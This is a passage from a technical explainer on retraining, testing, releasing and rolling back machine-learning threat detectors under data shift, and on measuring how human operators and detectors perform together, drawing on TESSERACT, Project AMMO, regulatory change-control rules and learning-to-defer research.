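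Suppose the old version in the running example has a threshold of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%. At the same threshold, the new version has a rate of 1.6%, so it raises 1,584 false alarms a month instead of 990. At 80 reviews a day, the extra 594 take one analyst more than seven working days.

| | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, threshold 0.5 | 690 | 990 |
| New version, threshold 0.5 | 880 | 1,584 |
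| New version, threshold reset | 850 | 990 |

With both versions at a threshold of 0.5, the new one catches 190 more attacks than the old one. When both raise the same number of false alarms, it catches 160 more. Catching the other 30 adds about 20 false alarms per attack. That may be worthwhile, but the team should decide that itself rather than leave it to an old setting.

The team can reset the threshold as it would for a misuse filter, by choosing the score that 1% of recent harmless items exceed. If it uses 10,000 such items that the new version has not trained on, the true rate would typically differ from 1% by about 0.1 percentage points. If the team has too few labelled items, it can choose the threshold that produces as many alerts as its operators can review, which requires no labels.

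### Testing the new version honestly

A test should resemble the detector's future work. *TESSERACT* sets three rules: all training items must be older than all test items, the harmless and malicious items in each test period must come from the same dates, and the share of malware must be realistic. The second rule matters because a detector could otherwise learn to recognise the age of an app. The study tested two published Android detectors on apps from 2014 to 2016 and showed how far F1 depends on these choices:

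| Test | Linear detector | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed at random, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones, 10% malware | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on older apps, tested on newer ones, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Trained on older apps, tested on newer ones, 90% malware in both | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The third row is the realistic one. Mixing the dates at random lets the detector train on close relatives of the malware it is tested on. The last row keeps the dates in order, but its score is high because the share of malware is unrealistic. If 90% of the items are malicious, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.95.

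The running example shows the same effect. The detector has an F1 of 0.62 in an ordinary month, when one item in 100 is harmful, and 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

New labels can serve first as test data and then as training data. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) reports that the researchers in the Android study retrained the detector each month and tested it on the next month's apps. A team can do this without extra labelling, provided it never tests a version on items used to train it.

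A test set of items picked for being hard distorts the comparison between the old and new versions. In the running example, operators label 500 items that the old version did not flag. The old version therefore has zero recall and no false alarms on this set, so the new version cannot do worse on recall or better on false alarms. A random sample of the whole stream avoids both distortions, and inverse-probability weighting can correct for unequal sampling, as in the audit.

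To detect forgetting, the team needs a separate test set of old threats. If a malware family accounts for 10 of the month's 1,000 attacks, a new version that misses all of them loses less than one point of recall, which the team could easily miss. With 100 stored examples of the family, a fall in recall from 90% to 60% would be obvious. The team should keep these examples out of training and report recall for each family separately. It should also leave them out of the main result, because the table suggests that old malware is easier to detect than future malware.

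A team that uses a classifier's scores to choose items for labelling or to pass cases to operators should also test whether those scores are reliable. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, argue that accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a detector's confidence remains reliable as the data change. The team should check, for example, that about 80% of items with a score near 0.8 are harmful.

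### Area under time

A detector's F1 on one month says little about how long it will stay useful. *TESSERACT* introduced the area under time (AUT), which summarises performance over N periods:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

where fₖ is the F1 score, or another measure, in period k. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in its first four months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and their mean gives an AUT of 0.75.

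The formula gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others. A second detector with scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 has an AUT of 0.80, so it ranks above the first detector even though its performance has just dropped sharply. A team should therefore also look at the monthly scores.

The length of the test can also change the ranking. In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, a neural network had a slightly higher AUT than a linear detector over two years (0.64 against 0.61), but over four years they were almost level, at 0.49 and 0.50. Retraining every month on the true label of every app raised these scores to 0.82 and 0.79. The higher scores are close to the best that retraining could achieve on these data, but they require far more labelling than most teams can do.

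Results also depend on which years are tested, an effect *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "temporal luck". On one dataset, every detector did much worse in 2016–2017 than in 2017–2018. The paper recommends repeating the test from several starting years and averaging the AUT (area under time). A team can also choose a retraining schedule by simulating monthly and quarterly updates on its own past data.

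### Silent running, staged release and rollback

Tests on stored data can miss faults in the live system, such as a feature that arrives in a different format. A shadow deployment, like the one described for misuse filters, can reveal these faults without letting the new version act on any item. In the running example, a week-long shadow deployment covers about 25,000 items and should produce about 460 alerts. If the team forgot to reset the threshold, it would see about 616 alerts. As with test-time adaptation, operators need to label only the items on which the old and new versions disagree.

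A shadow deployment can't show how people respond to the new version. Attackers may change their methods, and an update can disrupt operators' habits even if it is more accurate. The team should therefore start by giving the new version a small share of the traffic. With a fifth of the traffic for one week, it would check about 4,950 harmless items and raise about 50 false alarms at a rate of 1%, or 79 at 1.6%, which is a large enough difference to notice. Recall is harder to judge at this stage because the sample would contain only about 50 attacks.

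The team should split traffic by user or device, not by item. Otherwise, an attacker could resubmit a program that one version blocked, and it might reach the other version.

Rollback means returning to the old version when the new one fails. The team has to store the old model with its threshold and the code that computes its features, because the old version can't run without all three. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as 50% more alerts than expected in a day, to avoid debating this during an incident. After a rollback, the old version should rescore everything that the failed version let through. Three days of full traffic would be about 10,000 items.

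Returning to the old version also brings back its weaknesses. If the team replaced it because it missed a new attack, it will miss that attack again. Operators may then need a temporary rule or extra reviews until a repaired version is ready.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy has shortened this cycle for the models that its underwater drones use to find mines. Domino Data Lab, the main software contractor for Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), reports in *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* that before the project, retraining a model for new threats took 12 months and getting it onto the drones took six. One cause of the delay was that the Navy updated the software only when it maintained the hardware, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026).

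In 2022 the Navy began working with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The unit considered 30 proposals and chose five companies, which built tools to monitor, retrain and redeploy models. ExecutiveBiz reports that other organisations, including Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, developed the models. The Navy's drones can now receive a new model remotely when they surface, so crews no longer have to take them out of the water for an update.

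In the main trial, an exercise in the fall of 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. The tools cut the time for an update by 97%. In June 2024, Domino Data Lab (2024) reported two weeks for retraining and two weeks for deployment, but its later accounts give six days for each. The later figure fits better, since a 97% cut from six months leaves about five and a half days. All five companies had deployed their parts of the system by April 2024, according to Verdict (2024).

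The Navy also reported savings in labour. An official quoted in a Bloomberg article on gCaptain said the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter and needed 10 fewer sailors. These savings show that people have less to review, but not that the drones find more mines. A detector that flagged fewer objects would also shorten the review, even if it missed some mines.

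None of these accounts gives the detectors' recall or false alarm rate before or after an update. A naval commander expressed confidence in the models' performance but gave no figure. *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, from Fiddler AI, another contractor, says the company's tools help developers improve accuracy, but the only model output it includes is an illustration in which the model mistakes a plane for a ship. The Navy may have measured accuracy and kept the results secret because an enemy could exploit them. Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* does list validation among the system's purposes. But nobody can judge from the public record whether a model retrained in six days is as good as one that took a year.

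Contract values have grown much faster than the published evidence. The first contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the next award would extend the work beyond mines, and the 2026 contract that Stone reported is worth up to $99.7 million. In July 2026, the Navy adopted a strategy that measures progress by the average time from raw data to an effect in operations. A team under pressure to shorten that time could test less, so it should report recall on old and new mines, at the same false alarm rate, alongside every update time.

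### Rules on planned changes

Regulators that approve a detector have to decide whether each retrained version needs a new approval. In the United States, a 2022 law lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

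- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing, with the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

For example, the maker of a tumour detector could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms. The device must keep its intended use, so a version that also diagnosed another disease would normally need a new application.

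The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. It originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it, so a provider should check which date applies to its product.

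Many of the detectors discussed here fall outside these rules. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and its high-risk category for credit scoring makes an exception for fraud detection. A team without a regulator can still write a similar plan before it retrains. In the running example, the plan might allow monthly retraining on new labels and require a week of silent running. It could block a release if recall fell at a false positive rate of 1%, or if recall for any old family fell by more than 10 points. A new class or a policy change would need separate approval from whoever is responsible for the detector.

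## Measuring operators and detector together

A release plan based on the detector's recall leaves out the operators, who decide what happens to each alert. If an operator dismisses a correct alert, the attack gets through. A team therefore also has to measure joint performance, which is the quality of the final decisions.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what a team needs to know:

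- joint recall, the share of harmful items that the detector flags and an operator confirms
- the joint false positive rate, the share of harmless items that an operator wrongly confirms as harmful
- workload, the hours that operators spend on reviews
- delay, the time between an item's arrival and the final decision
- cost, which puts missed attacks, wrongful blocks, review hours and delays into one unit

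If there are several types of attack, joint recall is

Σ (share of attacks of this type × detector's recall on it × share of its alerts that operators confirm)

In an ordinary month of the running example, the detector catches 900 of 1,000 attacks. If operators confirm 95% of these, joint recall is 85.5%. In the month of the new attack, they still confirm 95% of the 630 flagged attacks of the old type, but only 60% of the 60 flagged new ones, because many operators don't recognise them. Joint recall is then (598.5 + 36) / 1,000, or 63.45%.

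Suppose operators also wrongly confirm 5% of the 990 false alarms. That leaves about 50 wrongful blocks, a joint false positive rate of 0.05%. Operator review removes almost all the false alarms, but it also lets through about 55 attacks that the detector had caught.

Review delays can grow while joint recall looks steady. At 80 reviews a day, one analyst can handle 1,680 alerts a month. If a retrained detector raises 1,830, the backlog grows by 150 a month. After six months, 900 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits more than 11 working days. The analyst may eventually confirm the same share of attacks, but ransomware will have done its damage by then. A team can set a deadline and count any attack confirmed after it as missed.

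### A trial with four arms

Joint recall on the new attack is low for two reasons: the detector misses 80% of these attacks, and operators dismiss 40% of the ones it flags. The team could retrain the detector, train the operators, or do both. Suppose retraining raises the detector's recall on the new type to 70%, a course raises the operators' confirmation rate to 90%, and nothing else changes. Joint recall on all attacks is then:

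| | Operators without the course | Operators with the course |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 63.45% | 65.25% |
| Retrained detector | 72.45% | 78.75% |

Retraining alone adds 9 points and the course alone adds 1.8, but together they add 15.3. The extra 4.5 points arise because the two rates multiply. Trained operators have little chance to use what they learned when they see only 60 new attacks with the old detector, compared with 210 with the retrained one.

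The order of the course and the retraining therefore matters. If each missed attack takes two analyst-days to clean up, as in the earlier example, the course saves 36 analyst-days a month with the old detector and 126 with the new one. A course that takes 50 analyst-days would save at least that much time in the first month only if the team had already retrained the detector.

Comparing joint recall before and after can't separate the two effects. If the team released the new detector and held the course in the same month, the detector might get credit for all 15.3 points. A trial with one arm for each cell of the table can separate them:

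1. Choose at random which operators take the course now and which take it later.
2. Give each operator alerts from the old detector on some days and from the retrained one on others, in random order and without saying which is which.
3. Set both detectors to the same false positive rate.
4. Establish the true labels independently, using full analyses and a random audit of unflagged items.
5. Compare joint recall on the new attack separately from joint recall on all attacks.

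The course has to vary between operators because nobody can unlearn it, but the detector can vary from day to day for the same operator.

The trial needs many attacks. If the team splits one month's 300 new attacks across four arms, each arm has 75. With the old detector, operators should confirm about nine attacks without the course and 14 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Detecting it reliably would take about 550 new attacks in each of those two arms.

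A less demanding design runs both detectors on every item. One operator who has taken the course and one who hasn't then review everything that either detector flags. The team can calculate joint recall for all four combinations from the same attacks. With 210 or more flagged new attacks, the difference between 60% and 90% would be obvious. This design takes twice as many reviews. It also assumes that operators would treat an alert the same way whichever detector raised it, which only the live trial can test.

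Either design will show whether the assumed rates hold. Operators, like the original detector, may find it harder to recognise the new attacks that only the retrained detector flags. If operators confirmed fewer than 60% of these attacks, retraining would add less than 9 points.

### Comparing the pair with each of its members

Adding people to a detector is worthwhile only if the pair does better than the alternatives. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) use the term "complementary performance" for a team that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) require only that the final decisions be better than they would be without the person.

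Comparing the operator-detector pair with the detector alone can mislead when operators review only alerts. Operators can remove alerts but not add any, so the pair's recall (63.45% here) can never exceed the detector's (69%), and its false positive rate can never be higher. A fair test compares them at the same recall or the same false positive rate. For example, the team could raise the detector's threshold until it produces only 50 false alarms. If the detector alone then caught 45% of attacks, the pair would be clearly better.

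An operator working alone should get the same working hours as the operator and detector together. In the time it takes to review 1,680 alerts, an operator could check 1,680 random items, which would contain about 17 attacks. The pair easily outperforms the operator alone, so the detector alone is the harder baseline to beat.

Schoeffer and colleagues split decisions by whether the person followed the AI and whether the AI was right. It follows from their definitions that

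accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI = correct overrides − wrong overrides

with both kinds of override as shares of all decisions. How often people follow the AI is therefore a poor measure. Take an AI that gets seven of ten cases right and a person who accepts seven of its answers. If the person overrides the three wrong answers, all ten decisions are right. If the person overrides three right answers, only four are.

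In the running example, operators correctly override about 940 false alarms and wrongly override about 55 attacks. The operators and detector together are therefore more accurate than a system that automatically blocks every flagged item. But if a missed attack costs more than 17 times as much as a wrongful block, the automatic system is cheaper, even before counting the operators' pay.

Research up to 2024 gave little reason to expect an operator and a detector to do better together than separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis covered 370 effects from 106 experiments. Combining them did improve performance when people alone outperformed the AI. This condition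 could become more common after the data shift, because a detector can fail on data that people still understand.

### How people rely on AI when the data change

Liu and colleagues tested this idea in 2021. They argued that earlier experiments had favoured the AI by testing it on data just like its training data. In their own experiments, participants either predicted whether defendants from two datasets would reoffend or guessed people's professions from short biographies. Some cases came from groups missing from the AI's training data. For example, an AI trained only on older defendants would also be tested on younger ones.

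On familiar data, the teams tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three datasets. On unfamiliar data the gap was smaller, and in the reoffending tasks the teams sometimes did slightly better than the AI, but not reliably. A smaller gap doesn't mean that the decisions were better, because the gap also shrinks if the AI gets worse and the people perform the same.

When the data were unfamiliar, the people agreed with the AI less often in the reoffending tasks, including when it was wrong, but more often with the biographies. According to a later paper by Lai, one of Liu's co-authors, *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also found that people relied on the model more when the data were unfamiliar, where the model was worse. A team therefore can't assume that its operators will notice a failing detector and compensate for it.

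Explanations didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues let some participants change the details of a case and watch how the AI's prediction changed. These participants were more likely to find the AI useful in the reoffending tasks, but their decisions were no better. They were also more likely to fixate on age and race. Since operators can like a tool without making better decisions, joint recall has to be measured directly.

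Warning users directly may work better. Park (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, converted a measure of how unfamiliar the data were into a confidence score for users. In a user study, the score helped people trust high-confidence results and disregard the others. The warning can help only if the measure detects the shift, and a new attack that resembles harmless items would still get a high confidence score.

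People can also decide in advance where to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 online workers acted as moderators. They searched comments by keyword, looked at the model's predictions and chose words for which they trusted the model. The system then acted on a comment only if it contained one of these words and the model classified it as toxic.

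These rules made the model more precise, whether or not its training data came from the same community. When the model was trained on similar comments, the rules and model together did better than either the model alone or ordinary keyword rules, which act on every comment containing a listed word. But participants would have done better with keyword rules alone when the model was trained on different comments.

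Lai and colleagues judged the rules by their precision and by how many comments they covered, because volunteer moderators rarely have time to look for everything. A team searching for attacks should also measure recall, because a new slur or a new kind of attack may match none of the chosen words, and the model would then not act on it.

### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

More recent experiments compare ways of organising the work. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people across the United States judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

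In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement. They did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure. The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, and tested them on 2,000 other people:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
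| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People did better when they were shown the AI's estimate, but still slightly worse than the AI alone. Having the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest worked better than either. With the cases divided this way, showing people the AI's estimate made no measurable difference.

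People made poor use of the AI mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The researchers' model estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true.

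Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Alone, it got 86.4% of statements right. The best division of work would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with the model's estimate in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers calculated these figures from the earlier participants' behaviour, assuming that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

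The statements in this experiment didn't change over time, and a shift in the data could undo the advantage of dividing the cases. The AI decided alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. A new attack scored at 8% would fall well below the lower threshold, and the system would let it through without an operator seeing it. A team that automates confident decisions still needs to audit a random sample of them.

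In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied another arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. This avoids the anchoring that can happen when people see the AI's answer first. Nobody used the arrangement live. Instead, the researchers combined more than 41,000 recorded judgments by people who had worked without AI, drawn from 10 datasets that included skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos.

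The arrangement was more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 points overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it becomes less accurate than AI advice overall once the AI gets fewer than about 53% of cases right. The AI was right 77% of the time in these datasets, but in the month of the new attack our detector gets only 20% of the new attacks right.

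A team could use this arrangement on alerts, though not on all 100,000 items. The detector has already flagged the alerts as harmful, so a second operator would review only those that the first one dismisses. In the running example, that adds 996 reviews, which would take more than 12 working days. If the second operator's mistakes were independent of the first's, joint recall would rise from 63% to 68%, and wrongful blocks from about 50 to 97. Operators tend to misjudge the same items, though, so the real gain in recall would be smaller.

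### Updates that upset operators' habits

Operators learn where a detector is reliable, and an update can make this knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this effect with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers inspected 150 objects with the help of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct answer earned them 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost them 16 cents. They could also have the right answer computed, but earned nothing for it.

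Accepting every answer earned nothing on average, so to make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. A player who learned this perfectly would earn 3.2 cents per object. After 75 objects, an update made Marvin right 85% of the time. For some players, the new mistakes were a subset of the old ones, while for others, Marvin started to fail on objects it used to get right.

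The update with new mistakes left teams worse off than no update, because players had to relearn when to trust Marvin. The update without new mistakes improved the teams' results. Suppose the old and new mistakes don't overlap and a player keeps following the old rule. The player now accepts right answers for 65% of objects and wrong ones for 15%, which earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. That is over 90% less than the player earned before the update, even though the AI is now more accurate.

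Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = items that both versions get right / items that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means no new mistakes. Training classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 gave scores from 0.40 to 0.76, although every classifier improved. Monthly updates rarely add that much data, so their scores should usually be higher.

To raise the score, a team can penalise new mistakes more heavily during retraining:

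loss = L + λ × (L on items that the old version got right)

With λ = 1, a mistake on an item the old version got right counts twice. In tests on three datasets, some extra compatibility barely reduced accuracy, but a very high compatibility score reduced it more. After a policy change, the team has to use the new labels to decide what the old version got right, or the penalty will preserve outdated answers. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes adapting the penalty to each user's experience, but a separate detector for each operator would be hard to test and maintain.

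The compatibility score does not capture a problem likely in alert reviews. Suppose operators have learned that alerts about games are nearly always false and dismiss them at a glance. A new attack then hides in games, and the retrained detector flags it. The detector has made no new mistakes, so its score is perfect, but operators dismiss the alerts out of habit. Before a release, the team should look for kinds of items on which the old and retrained detectors often disagree and show operators examples of each kind.

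### Learning to defer

Instead of fixing which cases go to people, a system can learn it. Learning to defer trains a classifier together with a router, which decides for each item whether the classifier or a person will answer. In the notation of Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the average loss to minimise is

E[(1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · 1(m ≠ y)]

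Here h(x) is the classifier's answer, m the person's answer and y the right one. The router's decision r(x) is 1 if it defers the item and 0 if not, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore counts the classifier's mistakes on items it keeps and the person's mistakes on the others. The best rule is to defer whenever

P(person is right, given x) ≥ P(classifier is right, given x)

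Suppose operators get 90% of items right. The router should defer an item with a score of 0.52 to them, because the detector has only a 52% chance of being right. The router should keep an item with a score of 0.03, because the detector is right 97% of the time at that score.

A program can't minimise this loss directly, because the number of mistakes changes in jumps. The usual substitute adds "defer" to the list of classes and minimises

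−log p(y) − 1(m = y) log p(defer)

The first part raises the probability of the right label. The second raises the probability of deferring, but only on training items that the person got right. Training therefore requires items with both a correct label and a person's own answer, which many teams don't record.

The basic loss doesn't account for people's time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each consultation. With a penalty of 0.1, asking an operator who is wrong 10% of the time has an expected loss of 0.20, so the router would leave an item with the detector if the detector is wrong on it 15% of the time. Without the penalty, the router would send that item to the operator. A team with a fixed number of review hours can raise the penalty until the deferred items fit within those hours.

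Covariate shift breaks the router for the same reason that it breaks the detector. The router learned from past items when the detector and the operators each tend to be right, and its estimates are poor where it had few examples. When a new attack scores 0.08, the router estimates that the detector is right about such items 92% of the time, so it leaves the decision to the detector. But the detector is wrong about every such attack, while operators would recognise 60% of them.

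*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a novelty test that sends unfamiliar cases to people and leaves the rest to the router. The method is for decisions such as setting the interest rate on a loan, where past data show only the result of the rate somebody chose. The same test would work for a detector.

Suppose a novelty test picks out 80% of the 240 new attacks that the detector missed, along with 1% of the other unflagged items. Operators would receive 192 more attacks and confirm 115 of them. Joint recall would rise from 63% to 75%, slightly more than retraining the detector achieved, and the team would need no new labels first. But operators would have to review about 1,170 more items, which would take nearly 15 working days at 80 a day. They would also block about 49 more harmless items.

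The remedy assumes that people handle unfamiliar cases better than the detector does. Gao and colleagues cite research in which people outperformed algorithms at pricing unusual orders. But if operators recognised only 20% of the new attacks, they would catch just 38 more for the same extra work. A team should measure how well its operators classify unfamiliar items before relying on the remedy.

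### When operators change too

Most methods for learning to defer assume that a person's accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In an image labelling project, nine people who had passed the attention checks lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions.

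Their router takes account of the time and of whether the person's recent answers were right. When the person tires, it leaves more cases to the classifier. They compared it with a standard router that ignores time:

| Task | Simulated person | Standard router | Router that follows changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, accuracy | Three patterns taken from real labellers | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
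| Chest X-rays, AUROC | A radiologist over a working week | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Hate speech, accuracy | Three invented patterns | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |

AUROC is the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The people in all these tests were simulated, and for the X-rays the researchers exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart. They also replayed the three labellers' real answers to 200 images each. The gains were similar to those with simulated people, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. The researchers haven't tested the system with working clinicians or moderators.

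Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern over time. On the everyday images, withholding all feedback on the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A team whose operators reliably tire before lunch might therefore get much of the benefit from a better rota. Feedback became more useful when the simulated person departed from the usual pattern.

Dang and colleagues consider several experts whose accuracy and availability both vary. Their system learns during use, and its only feedback is whether the answer it chose was right. It usually picks the option that looks best, but sometimes picks one at random. Without the random choices, it could not detect improvement in an operator it had stopped consulting. In the running example, a team could assign 5% of alerts, or 84 a month, to randomly chosen operators.

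They proved that, under certain assumptions, the system's average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy, but slowly, since halving the guaranteed gap takes eight times as many items. In their main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four categories with the help of three experts, which were also artificial. At the start, each expert always recognised two categories and guessed on the others. The system kept choosing suitable experts as their knowledge changed.

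Mou and colleagues assume that the classification task stays the same while the person changes. A team facing new attacks has to expect both to change, and a fall in joint recall doesn't show which did. To find out, the team can mix old items with known labels into the alert queue. If operators used to confirm 95 of 100 known attacks and now confirm 85 of the same attacks, the operators have changed. If they still confirm 95 but dismiss many of the new attacks, they need training on the new type. The team should replace these test items regularly so that operators don't start recognising them.

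Calculating the area under time for joint recall as well as for the detector's F1 would show whether the operators and detector together keep performing well over several months. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of individual operators to monitor workers, and recommend using the records only to decide who handles which case. They also want operators to be able to overrule the system when it takes cases away from them, because it can be wrong about who is tired.
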